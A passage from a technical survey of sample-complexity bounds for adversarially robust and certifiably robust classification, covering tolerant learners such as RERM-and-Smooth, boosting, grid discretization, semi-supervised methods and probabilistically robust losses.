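TPaS needs exponentially many examples because it draws only one random point from the ball around each training input. If the data are tolerantly realizable, however, a learner can treat every point in that ball as having the input's label, so it can check any number of these points without collecting more examples. The number of examples such a learner needs grows only linearly with $d$.

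### Boosting until the errors are small enough to smooth away

The paper by Ashtiani and colleagues that introduced TPaS also contains the first such learner. Like TPaS, it has to push the base classifier's error on the large balls below the threshold $\lambda = \frac13\big(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\big)^d$ so that smoothing can then make the classifier robust. TPaS does this by collecting data, whereas this learner does it by computation on the training inputs only, and a compression argument then extends the result to new inputs.

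The computation is boosting. In each round, the learner weights the points in the large balls, finds a hypothesis whose weighted error is at most one third, and then raises the weight of the points that hypothesis misclassifies. After $T$ rounds, the majority vote of the hypotheses misclassifies at most a fraction $e^{-T/18}$ of the points, so even an exponentially small target error takes a moderate number of rounds. All $m$ balls count equally, so a total error of $\lambda/m$ leaves no ball with an error above $\lambda$, and $T = 18\ln(2m/\lambda)$ rounds are enough to reach it. With 10,000 examples and $\gamma = 1$, that is 323 rounds in ten dimensions and about 9,980 for the 784-pixel digits.

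Each of these hypotheses depends on few training examples. VC theory guarantees a set of order $v$ points from the balls such that any hypothesis that is right on all of them has a weighted error of at most one third. Every point in the set comes from the ball around some training example, so the learner can run RERM at radius $(1+\gamma)r$ on those order $v$ examples and get a suitable hypothesis. About $vT$ examples therefore fix the whole vote, up to logarithms. The final smoothing uses no data and removes every remaining robust error on the training set. The compression bound from the 2019 boosting learner now applies, and gives

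$$m = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{v\,d\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For the digits with $\gamma = 1$, the factor of $3\cdot10^{236}$ in the TPaS bound becomes $784\ln 2 \approx 543$. The same authors also obtain an agnostic bound, with $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$, by boosting on the largest part of the training set that some hypothesis labels robustly.

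The bound also no longer depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$. The 2019 learner needed order $v^*$ voters to keep its majority vote correct at every perturbation of every training example. With a final smoothing step, the vote may be wrong on a share $\lambda$ of each ball, so boosting can stop earlier.

This is infeasible as an algorithm in high dimension, because the proof runs boosting on a finite set of points used in place of the balls. The size of that set is proportional to $m^2/\lambda^2$, which is more than $10^{470}$ for the digits.

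### RERM-and-Smooth

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, by the same three authors, gets nearly the same bound without boosting. The learner has two steps:

1. Run RERM once at the larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$ to get a hypothesis $\hat h$.
2. At a new input $x$, return the label that $\hat h$ gives to most of the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $x$.

The second step is the same as in TPaS. Only the training differs, and there the adversary replaces the random noise.

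RERM alone can fail because of errors at isolated points. Smoothing removes these errors, so the only ones that matter are those that fill a substantial fraction of some small ball. A finite set of test points is enough to detect them.

**Finite nets.** For each input $x$, let $C(x)$ be a $\lambda$-net of the large ball, meaning a finite set of points in the ball such that whenever a hypothesis in $H$ gives some label to at least a share $\lambda$ of the ball, it also gives that label to at least one point of $C(x)$. Random points form a $\lambda$-net with good probability, because $k$ of them all miss a region with share $\lambda$ with probability only $(1-\lambda)^k$, and the VC dimension limits the number of different regions they must hit. Up to a logarithmic factor, $k = v/\lambda$ points are enough.

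**Smoothed errors leave a trace in the net.** Write $R_C(h)$ for the probability that $h$ mislabels at least one net point of a random example, and $\bar h$ for the smoothed version of $h$. Then for every hypothesis in the class,

$$R_r(\bar h) \;\le\; R_C(h) \;\le\; R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the net lies inside the large ball. For the left-hand inequality, suppose that the adversary can move $x$ to a point $z$ within distance $r$ where $\bar h$ is wrong. Then $h$ mislabels at least half of the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$. This small ball lies inside the large one and makes up a fraction $3\lambda$ of it, so $h$ mislabels at least a fraction $1.5\lambda$ of the large ball. The net must therefore contain a point that $h$ mislabels. Because this argument applies to each example separately, the step from noise error to robust error no longer needs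 Markov's inequality.

**Nets are cheap to learn.** With only $k$ possible perturbations per example, the patterns of errors are limited. Take $q$ examples, which have $kq$ net points in total. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label these points in at most $(ekq/v)^v$ ways, and each labelling determines which of the $q$ examples contain an error. To produce all $2^q$ patterns, the class would need

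$$2^q \le \left(\frac{ekq}{v}\right)^v,$$

which is possible only if $q$ is at most of order $v\log k$. For $k$ equal to a million, for example, $q$ can be no more than about $26v$. The net errors thus have a VC dimension of order $v\log k$, and ordinary learning theory applies to them.

RERM makes no errors on the large balls around the training examples, so it makes none on their nets either. With order $v\log k/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, $R_C(\hat h)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and by the inequality above, so is the robust error of the smoothed classifier. The net size $k$ is exponential in $d$, but the number of examples depends only on $\log k$, which is of order $\log v + d\log(1+1/\gamma)$. This gives the best tolerant bound from before 2026, quoted earlier in the comparison with the bagged vote. The nets appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct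 them.

For linear classifiers in ten dimensions with $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 11,000 examples, ignoring constants and the hidden logarithms. Ordinary learning needs about 1,400 and TPaS 4.3 million.

### The linear factor is real when the tolerance is small

For small $\gamma$, no proof can remove $d$ from this bound if RERM is allowed to return any hypothesis with the fewest robust errors. The following example shows this by direct calculation and is not a published theorem. It replaces the bad points in the class from the section on RERM with bad balls, which smoothing does not remove.

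At least $(1/(2\gamma))^d$ non-overlapping balls of radius $\gamma r$ can have their centres within distance $r$ of an input. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $d = 784$ this is $5^{784}$, or about $2^{1820}$. Take 1,820 inputs far apart, all with label 1, and one hypothesis for every subset of them. Each hypothesis returns 0 on a private ball near each member of its subset and 1 everywhere else. There are enough balls that no two hypotheses need to share one, so $v = 1$. Suppose the data are distributed uniformly over the 1,820 inputs and the learner gets 910 examples. RERM may return the hypothesis for the subset of all inputs missing from those examples, which is at least half of the inputs. At the centre of each of this hypothesis's private balls, every vote is for 0, so smoothing does not change the prediction there, and the robust error is at least one half.

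Concentrating most of the data on one harmless input turns this into a lower bound of order $d\log(1/(2\gamma))/\varepsilon$ for RERM-and-Smooth, with $v = 1$. Montasser's bagged vote needs only on the order of $(1+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples for the same class.

The construction fails at $\gamma = 1$. A ball of radius $r$ whose centre is within $r$ of $x$ always contains $x$, so two hypotheses cannot have separate bad balls near the same input. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* asks whether the dependence on $d$ can be removed at $\gamma = 1$. It cites as encouraging a 2021 learner that has no dependence on $d$ in this case but is given the test inputs in advance. The 2026 bounds remove $d$ for every $\gamma$, but they use many RERM calls, so the question remains open for a single call followed by smoothing.

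### A grid for the agnostic setting

The same paper gives a second learner, RERM-and-Discretize, for data on which no hypothesis is perfect. It fixes one set of points for the whole space, such as a grid, so that every point in the space is within $\gamma r$ of a grid point. RERM then minimizes the number of training examples that have a mislabelled grid point within $(1+\gamma)r$. For a new input, the learner returns the label that $\hat h$ gives to the nearest grid point.

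The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If the output is wrong at some $z$ within $r$ of $x$, then $\hat h$ mislabels the grid point nearest to $z$. That grid point is within $\gamma r$ of $z$, and so within $(1+\gamma)r$ of $x$, so RERM would have counted it as an error at $x$. The robust error of the output is therefore at most the grid error of $\hat h$. Since each ball contains a finite number $k$ of grid points, the grid errors again have a VC dimension of order $v\log k$.

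In $d$ dimensions a grid with spacing $2\gamma r/\sqrt d$ is fine enough, and $\log k$ is then of order $d(\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log d)$. This gives

$$m = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{v\,d\big(\log(1+1/\gamma)+\log d\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

in the agnostic setting, and the same with $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$ in the realizable one. The paper describes this as a slight improvement because the $\log v$ is gone. The grid adds a term $d\log d$, however, which is usually larger. One can avoid both terms by replacing the grid with a maximal set of points that are at least $\gamma r$ apart. Every point of the space then has a member of the set within $\gamma r$, and no large ball contains more than $(3+2/\gamma)^d$ of them. Such a set is just harder to write down than a grid.

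The paper's agnostic version of RERM-and-Smooth requires knowing the nets, which makes it much less appealing, but the original two-step learner already works in the agnostic setting without any change. Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis at the larger radius. On the training set, $\hat h$ has no more net errors than large-ball errors, and no more large-ball errors than $h^*$. Since $h^*$ is a single fixed hypothesis, its error rate on the training set is close to its true rate. With order $v\log k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, the net error rates of all hypotheses are also close to their true rates. So $R_C(\hat h)$ exceeds $R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h^*)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ (after adjusting constants), and the same bound holds for the smoothed classifier.

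### Why the smoothing step cannot be dropped

Both learners output a classifier outside $H$, but it can differ from $\hat h$ only near the decision boundary. If $\hat h$ gives every point within $\gamma r$ of $x$ the same label, the smoothed or discretized classifier also gives $x$ that label. The paper calls such learners "almost proper".

Skipping the last step and using $\hat h$ itself would be simpler. The 2019 example of a class that no proper learner can learn robustly does not immediately rule this out, because it does not address tolerance. If all the bad points lay at distance $0.95r$ from the inputs, they would matter to an adversary with radius $r$, but the failure might disappear under a different benchmark. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* rules out this possibility by using bad points that are present at every radius.

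The construction works on a line. Take $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are far apart, and reserve a different prime number $p$ for each subset of them. The hypothesis for a subset gives the wrong label at the points

$$x_j + \frac{r}{p},\quad x_j + \frac{r}{p^2},\quad x_j + \frac{r}{p^3},\ \dots$$

for every $x_j$ in the subset, and the right label everywhere else. Powers of different primes are never equal, so no two hypotheses share a bad point and $v = 1$. The bad points come arbitrarily close to $x_j$. A hypothesis that fails at $x_j$ against an adversary with radius $(1+\gamma)r$ therefore also fails against one with radius $r$, or with any smaller radius, and tolerance makes no difference.

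The rest of the argument is the same as in 2019, and it shows that every proper learner fails at every sample size. The result holds in any dimension, because the line can be placed inside a space of any dimension. Smoothing helps because the bad points of a hypothesis have total length zero, so they don't affect a vote over any interval.

### When RERM alone is enough

Hypotheses that are wrong at scattered single points are odd, and *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) studies classes that contain none of them. It assumes that the hypotheses are regular. A hypothesis is regular at scale $\alpha$ if every point lies in some ball of radius $\alpha$ on which the hypothesis returns a single label. The point need not be the centre of the ball. Linear classifiers are regular at every scale, because every point lies in a ball of radius $\alpha$ on its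 own side of the boundary, however large $\alpha$ is. A hypothesis that returns 1 only on a very short interval is not regular unless $\alpha$ is even smaller.

For regular classes, a slightly modified RERM is a tolerant learner without any smoothing, and Ashtiani and colleagues describe its sample complexity as polynomial in both $v$ and $d$. The net argument shows why this should be so. Suppose the class is regular at scale $\gamma r/2$ and $\hat h$ mislabels a point $z$ within $r$ of $x$. Then $\hat h$ mislabels a whole ball of radius $\gamma r/2$ that contains $z$. No point of that ball is farther than $\gamma r$ from $z$, so it lies inside the large ball around $x$ and makes up a share

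$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{2(1+\gamma)}\right)^d$$

of it. A net for regions of this size catches the error, and the rest of the proof is as before, with $d\log(2+2/\gamma)$ in place of $d\log(1+1/\gamma)$. Regularity does the work of smoothing, since it ensures that an error is never small enough to slip through the net.

It is doubtful that this covers neural networks. A network's design does not prevent it from giving a label to a region much thinner than $\gamma r$, and adversarial examples suggest that trained networks have such regions. Applying the theorem would require knowing how thin they are.

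Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner for classes with a finite projection number does not require regularity or tolerance, but it must train many RERMs, whereas one is enough for a regular class.

### Replacing labelled examples with unlabelled ones

The bounds so far count labelled examples, but labels are often harder to get than inputs. Unlabelled inputs can replace many of the labelled examples. How many they can replace depends on a second dimension, $v_{\text{rob}}$, the largest number of inputs whose balls of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ the class can label in every possible way, with one label for each entire ball. It is never larger than $v$ and can be much smaller. If a class can label 100 points in every way, but only when they all lie within $r$ of each other, then $v$ is 100 and $v_{\text{rob}}$ is at most 1, because overlapping balls cannot have different labels.

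The semi-supervised learner in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* takes $m_u$ unlabelled inputs and runs RERM at the larger radius on every possible labelling of them. Whenever a hypothesis fits a labelling without robust errors, the learner adds that hypothesis to a list. One of the labellings is the true one, so the list contains a hypothesis with low error, provided $m_u$ is about as large as the training set that RERM-and-Discretize would need. The learner needs labelled examples only to choose such a hypothesis from the list, which by Sauer's lemma has at most about $m_u^{v_{\text{rob}}}$ members. Finally, it again uses the label at the nearest grid point.

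The paper states a labelled sample complexity of order $(v_{\text{rob}}\log m_u + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Because the list is finite and contains a nearly perfect hypothesis, a standard union bound improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$.

With $v = 100$, $v_{\text{rob}} = 5$, ten dimensions, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the semi-supervised learner needs about 300,000 unlabelled inputs and 6,300 labelled ones, ignoring constants. Before 2026 that would have been a large reduction in labels, since RERM-and-Discretize needs 300,000. But the bagged vote now needs only about 10,300 labelled examples and no unlabelled ones. The semi-supervised learner also has to go through $2^{300{,}000}$ labellings. Even if it could skip every labelling that no hypothesis fits, up to $10^{26}$ would remain.

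In the agnostic setting the guarantee is weaker. The list can become too long, so the learner prunes it. If two hypotheses agree wherever both are robust, it keeps the one that is robust on more of the unlabelled inputs. When the best hypothesis has a robust error of $R^*$, its replacement may differ from it on up to $2R^*$ of the inputs and can have an error of $3R^*$. If the best robust error is 10%, the guarantee is only 30% plus $\varepsilon$. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour had earlier obtained the same factor of 3 without tolerance, and also showed that no bound based on $v_{\text{rob}}$ alone can hold for a fully agnostic learner.

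That earlier method can use any supervised robust learner as a subroutine, and its unlabelled sample size depends on which one it uses. With the agnostic learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri, it needs on the order of $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled inputs, with no tolerance and no dependence on $d$. So the 2026 results also improve semi-supervised learning.

### What the smoothing learners still offer

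The table gives realizable bounds, without the $\log(1/\delta)$ terms and, except in the first and last rows, up to logarithms.

| Learner | Assumptions | Labelled examples | Oracle calls | Output | Growth with $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPaS | tolerance | $(1+1/\gamma)^d\,v/\varepsilon$ | 1 ordinary learner | smoothed hypothesis | exponential |
| Compression learner | tolerance | $v\,d\log(1+1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$ | about $d\log(1+1/\gamma)+\log m$ RERMs, in sequence | smoothed vote | linear |
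| RERM-and-Smooth | tolerance | $v(\log v + d\log(1+1/\gamma))/\varepsilon$ | 1 RERM | smoothed hypothesis | linear |
| RERM-and-Discretize | tolerance, a grid | $v\,d(\log(1+1/\gamma)+\log d)/\varepsilon$ | 1 RERM on grid points | hypothesis rounded to the grid | $d\log d$ |
| RERM alone | tolerance, regular class | $v(\log v + d\log(2+2/\gamma))/\varepsilon$ | 1 RERM | member of $H$ | linear |
| Semi-supervised | tolerance, a grid, unlabelled inputs | $v_{\text{rob}}\log m_u/\varepsilon$ | up to $2^{m_u}$ RERMs | hypothesis rounded to the grid | logarithmic, through $m_u$ |
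| Bagged vote (Montasser) | none | $v/\varepsilon$ | order $v^*$ RERMs, in parallel | vote over hypotheses | none |

Smoothing's only clear remaining advantage is that it calls RERM once, so tolerance now saves training runs instead of examples. For a class with $v = 10$ and images of 784 pixels, the bounds suggest, ignoring constants, that RERM-and-Smooth at $\gamma = 1$ needs about 400 times as many examples as the bagged vote. But it trains only one classifier, while bagging may have to train 2,047 in the worst case. That case is probably rare. Montasser notes that $v^*$ is only polynomially larger than $v$ for feed-forward networks with threshold units, and when $v^*$ is moderate, smoothing looks like a poor trade wherever labels cost more than computing time.

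Prediction also remains simpler, since the user stores one hypothesis and evaluates it at random points near the input.

RERM-and-Smooth guarantees that most inputs are robust at radius $r$, but its vote over a ball of radius $\gamma r$ can certify only a small radius for a single image. With $\gamma = 1$ and 784 pixels, the overlap formula for ball noise gives a certified radius of just $0.048r$, even if the vote is unanimous. Certifying radius $r$ would require a voting ball of radius at least $21r$, and the realizable bound would then apply only if some hypothesis were correct everywhere within $22r$ of nearly every image.

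## Learning when most, but not all, noisy copies must be labelled correctly

RERM searches for a hypothesis that labels every point of a ball correctly, which is more than a Gaussian certificate requires. For a certified radius of $r = \sigma$, the base classifier may mislabel up to 15.9% of the noisy copies of an input, wherever they lie. A learner can use this tolerance if its loss counts an input as an error only when too many of the input's noisy copies are mislabelled.

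### Certified error as a loss

From here on, let $\rho = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$ be the largest noise error that a certificate of radius $r$ allows. Written as an average loss, the certified error for two labels is

$$\text{certified error at } r = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\Pr_\xi[h(x+\xi)\ne y] > \rho\big\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

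Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed this loss for general noise distributions, but for a different purpose. They use $h$ itself, without a vote, and accept that a small share of perturbations will fool it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each colour value could change by at most 8/255. Their network correctly labelled at least 99% of random perturbations for 88.6% of the test images, compared with 82.9% for the best competing method. An attack that chose the perturbation within the same limits cut the network's accuracy to 0.7%, so a low loss guarantees little about how the network itself handles chosen perturbations. But with Gaussian noise and a vote, the same loss counts exactly the inputs that lack a correct certificate, and a certificate covers every perturbation shorter than $r$.

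Robey and colleagues also proved that their kind of robustness reduces accuracy very little in high dimension. Their data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each label, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius $\lambda$. For any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and one half, the best linear classifier has a loss only about $1/\sqrt d$ above the lowest possible ordinary error. This gap shrinks as $d$ grows because the classifier needs a smaller margin. A random point in the ball has a standard deviation of about $\lambda/\sqrt d$ in any one direction, so the required margin is only $\lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)/\sqrt d$. For $\rho = 0.01$ and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, this margin is 4% of $\lambda$.

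### A class with nothing to learn

The same paper shows that for every $\rho_0$ between 0 and one half, there is a class that needs order $\log(1/\rho_0)/\varepsilon^2$ examples if $\rho = 0$, but only order $1/\varepsilon^2$ if $\rho$ lies between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$.

The construction modifies the 2019 class of Montasser and colleagues on about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ inputs, replacing each bad point with a small private region. Together, these regions never take up more than a share $\rho_0$ of the noise around any point. At $\rho = 0$, every private region counts as an error and the class produces all possible patterns of errors, but once $\rho$ reaches $\rho_0$, none of the regions counts as an error.

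All hypotheses then have the same loss on every example, so a learner can pick any of them without looking at data. The remaining $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are needed only to estimate this shared loss, because Robey and colleagues define sample complexity by how accurately the lowest achievable loss can be estimated from the training set. The savings are also modest for such an extreme class. When $\rho_0$ is one in a million, there are 21 inputs.

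For proper learners, probabilistically robust learning does not in general have the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. Robey and colleagues write in their introduction that the two sample complexities are the same, without restricting the claim to a constructed class.

### An exact threshold can defeat every proper learner

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) showed in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for every $\rho \in [0, 1)$ there is a class with $v \le 1$ that no proper learner can learn under this loss. Private regions alone would not be enough to prove this, because each region would have to take up more than a share $\rho$ of the noise to count as an error, and only a few disjoint regions of that size fit around one input.

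Raman and colleagues solve this by having every hypothesis in the class mislabel the same region around each of $k$ inputs. Each region takes up exactly a share $\rho$ of the noise, the most the loss allows, so any further error, however small, pushes the input over the threshold. Each hypothesis also mislabels a tiny private region near each input in its own subset of the $k$ inputs. All $2^k$ patterns of errors occur, so the loss has VC dimension at least $k$. The class itself still has $v = 1$, because all hypotheses agree on the shared regions and no two share a private region. The rest of the proof follows the 2019 argument with $3m$ inputs, and a proper learner with $m$ examples again has an expected loss of at least 1/4 on some distribution.

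The original construction uses noise that is uniform in a ball and never reaches the neighbouring inputs. Gaussian noise does reach them, but the construction still works, by a direct calculation that is not a published theorem. For a small number $a$, let each shared region contain a fraction $\rho - a$ of the noise around its input and each private region a fraction $2a$, and place the inputs so far apart that a noisy copy lands near any other input with probability below $a/2$. The noise error is then below $\rho$ at inputs outside a hypothesis's subset and at least $\rho + a$ at inputs inside it. The regions fit if $2^k a \le 1-\rho$, and the VC dimension of the class does not depend on the noise. The argument needs $\rho > 0$, which holds for every finite radius.

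This matters because the usual smoothing recipe takes its base classifier from $H$, and for some classes no choice from $H$ based on a finite training set reliably gives a low certified error. Smoothing had seemed to escape the 2019 impossibility result because a smoothed classifier usually lies outside $H$. A vote over several hypotheses would work as the base classifier here, because the majority of any three errs only on the shared regions, which leaves every input just below the threshold.

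The 2026 proofs do not show that such votes succeed in general. For each example, Hanneke and Shaeiri fix one witness point that every hypothesis trained on that example must label correctly. No such point exists under the present loss, because a hypothesis may mislabel any set of noisy copies whose share is at most $\rho$. Montasser's proof also relies on each RERM labelling every allowed perturbation of its own training examples correctly.

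The failure depends on tiny differences in the certified radius. With ten inputs and $r = \sigma$, 512 private regions must share 84% of the noise around each input, which leaves at most 0.16% for each. Such a region reduces the certified radius by less than $0.01\sigma$. To make a learner with 100 examples fail, the construction needs 300 inputs, and the private regions shrink to about $10^{-90}$ of the noise. Nobody could detect an error that small by drawing noisy copies, and the lost radius would be too small to matter.

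### Replacing the jump with a slope

Raman and colleagues also showed that the difficulty comes from the jump at $\rho$. Suppose the loss at an example is a function of the noise error $q(x)$ with slope at most $L$. Then ordinary empirical risk minimization with this loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best hypothesis, using on the order of

$$\frac{v L^2\log(L/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

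examples.

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses of any hypothesis in the class can correlate with random coin tosses, one per training example. If the largest possible correlation is small, low training loss is unlikely to be luck. Applying a function with slope at most $L$ multiplies this correlation by at most $L$. The noise error is an average over noise vectors $\xi$, so its largest correlation is at most the average of the largest correlations for each fixed $\xi$. For a fixed $\xi$, the learner only has to label the shifted points $x_i + \xi$, and the ordinary theory gives a correlation of order $\sqrt{v/m}$, up to a logarithm, with no explicit dependence on the dimension $d$ or the noise level.

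For certification, a useful member of this family is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{\rho},\, 1\right),$$

which has slope $1/\rho$ and is never below the certified-error loss. The Markov bound from the discussion of noisy training uses $q(x)/\rho$ without the cap, so a few very bad inputs can ruin it. For example, suppose 2% of the inputs have a noise error of one half and the rest have none. The average noise error is 1%, and at $r = 2\sigma$ the Markov bound is 44%. The capped loss averages 2%, which is the true certified error.

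Robey and colleagues train with nearly this loss. Because the jump gives no useful gradient, they minimize the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the noisy copies, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. If the loss on each copy is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average equals $\min(q(x)/\rho, 1)$. For neural networks, they use a differentiable loss on each copy instead.

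For some losses of this kind, a class can be learnable without having finite VC dimension. Raman and colleagues consider classifiers on a line that return the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$, with any frequency $\omega$, a class with infinite VC dimension. If the noise multiplies the input by a random number between $-1$ and 1, every hypothesis with $\omega \ne 0$ returns each label half the time at every $x \ne 0$. This leaves only two distinguishable functions in the class. As in the class of Robey and colleagues, the noise makes learning easy by removing the differences between hypotheses. But here the hypotheses with $\omega \ne 0$ also mislabel half the noisy copies of every $x \ne 0$, so their predictions there can't be certified.

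### Competing with a slightly larger certified radius

Tolerance offers another way around the exact threshold. Let the learner compete with the best hypothesis at a larger certified radius $r^* > r$, which corresponds to a stricter limit $\rho^* = \Phi(-r^*/\sigma)$ on the noise error. The learner picks the hypothesis in $H$ with the fewest training examples whose noise error exceeds $\rho^*$. Raman and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss at $\rho$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best loss at $\rho^*$ if

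$$m \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{v}{(\rho-\rho^*)^2}\log\frac{1}{(\rho-\rho^*)\,\varepsilon} + \log\frac1\delta\right).$$

The proof uses a ramp loss, which the learner never has to compute. This loss is 0 up to $\rho^*$, rises linearly to 1 at $\rho$, and stays at 1 beyond that. The rising part has slope $1/(\rho-\rho^*)$, so the previous theorem applies to the ramp loss, which lies between the losses with thresholds $\rho$ and $\rho^*$.

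For Gaussian noise, the gap between the thresholds translates into radii as follows.

| Radius $r$ | Benchmark radius $r^*$ | $\rho$ | $\rho^*$ | Factor $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | $0.625\sigma$ | 0.309 | 0.266 | 550 |
| $\sigma$ | $1.01\sigma$ | 0.159 | 0.156 | 170,000 |
| $\sigma$ | $1.25\sigma$ | 0.159 | 0.106 | 356 |
| $\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ | 0.159 | 0.023 | 54 |
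| $2\sigma$ | $2.5\sigma$ | 0.023 | 0.006 | 3,700 |
| $3\sigma$ | $3.75\sigma$ | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 630,000 |

When the benchmark radius is 25% larger than $r$, the factor is smallest near $r = 0.9\sigma$ and grows quickly for larger radii, where both thresholds are close to zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for $v = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = \sigma$ is about 356 million examples, compared with about a million for ordinary agnostic learning.

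### The gap should cost only a logarithm

This quadratic dependence on the gap comes from the proof. The finite nets that served to analyse RERM-and-Smooth give a better bound for the same learner, again by a direct argument and not a published theorem. For each input $x$, there is a set of order $v/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$ points on which every hypothesis in $H$ has nearly the same share of errors as on the Gaussian cloud around $x$, to within half the gap. Count $x$ as an error if the share on this finite set exceeds the midpoint of $\rho$ and $\rho^*$. This loss also lies between the losses at the two thresholds. By Sauer's lemma its VC dimension is of order $v\log\big(v/(\rho-\rho^*)\big)$, so

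$$m = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{v\log\frac{v}{\rho-\rho^*} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples are enough. For $v = 100$, $r = \sigma$ and $r^* = 1.25\sigma$, the factor of 356 falls to about 23.

Some dependence on the logarithm of the gap $\rho - \rho^*$ is unavoidable if the learner may return any hypothesis with the fewest errors. With a tolerance, each private region in the construction of Raman and colleagues must contain more than a fraction $\rho - \rho^*$ of the noise. At $r = \sigma$ and $r^* = 1.25\sigma$, only 16 such regions fit around an input, so the construction is limited to five inputs. As the gap shrinks, the construction can include about $\log_2\big(1/(\rho-\rho^*)\big)$ inputs, and the learner may fail on all the inputs it has not seen.

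If some hypothesis has zero certified error at $r^*$, the same argument gives the realizable rate, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$. Such a hypothesis can exist even when none has zero average noise error. In the earlier example with half the data at $-1$, half at 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the Markov bound at $r = 0.5$ stays at 14% or above however many examples there are. But the threshold at 0 has zero certified error at $r^* = 0.625$, so a learner that minimizes the number of inputs above $\rho^*$ can bring the certified error at $r = 0.5$ arbitrarily close to zero with enough examples.

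The new bound contains neither $d$ nor $v^*$, and the learner outputs one hypothesis to be smoothed. The bound for RERM-and-Smooth grows linearly with $d$, but it uses a different benchmark. RERM-and-Smooth is compared with hypotheses that are right everywhere within $(1+\gamma)r$ of an input, whereas the new learner is compared with hypotheses that are right on most Gaussian copies, which lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ away. For linear classifiers the two requirements are the same up to the choice of radius, because the certified radius equals the margin. For other classes, a small bound on $m$ may guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as a poor benchmark. The bound also assumes an idealized optimizer that can minimize the number of inputs above a threshold, which is a hard computational problem.

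Raman and colleagues prove a related theorem for RERM on a bounded perturbation set. Once $m$ is of order $v/(\rho\varepsilon)^2$, up to logarithms, the share of inputs with a noise error above $\rho$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best robust error in the class, for any noise distribution on that set. RERM followed by smoothing can therefore give certificates of a useful size. For handwritten digits, a vote over balls of radius $28r$ allows a noise error of about 12%, as computed earlier. If RERM trains at the same radius, the theorem applies with $\rho \approx 0.12$, so $1/\rho^2$ is about 70. This helps only if some hypothesis is right everywhere within that radius of most digits.

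### How many noisy copies per training example

The losses above depend on the exact noise error at each training example, which one can only estimate from noisy copies. The number of copies needed depends on the loss.

For the average noise error, one copy per example is enough, as in the earlier bounds for training on noisy data.

For the threshold loss, the learner must know whether each example's noise error is above or below the threshold for every hypothesis it considers. By standard VC theory, on the order of $(v + \log(m/\delta))/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$ noisy copies of each example are enough to estimate these errors accurately for all hypotheses. With $v = 100$, $r = \sigma$ and $r^* = 1.25\sigma$, this is about 40,000 copies per example, ignoring constants.

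In practice people use far fewer copies. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tried between 1 and 20 per image and used 20 because more copies gave more robustness. With 20 copies, the smallest measurable nonzero noise error is 5%, so under a limit of $\rho = 0.01$ a single wrong copy counts as a complete failure. This may partly explain why Robey often got better results by training with a larger $\rho$, even when the test used a small one. He suggests that training is unstable for small $\rho$.

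Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give bounds on both the labelled examples and the noisy copies. In their setting, the adversary chooses a distribution $u$ from a set $\mathcal U(x)$, and the classifier receives a random point drawn from it. The loss is

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{u\in\mathcal U(x)} \Pr_{z\sim u}\big[h(z)\ne y\big]\Big].$$

This error is the ordinary robust error when every distribution in $\mathcal U(x)$ is concentrated on a single point, and the average noise error when $\mathcal U(x)$ contains only the Gaussian around $x$. The definition also covers defences that round an image's pixel values to a few levels so that the adversary has fewer distinct perturbations to choose from.

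Suppose $\mathcal U(x)$ contains at most $K$ distributions, and the learner draws $M$ copies from each for every example, with $M$ of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss on these copies works with

$$O\!\left(\frac{v\log(MK/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta) + 1/\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad O\!\left(\frac{v\log(MK/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

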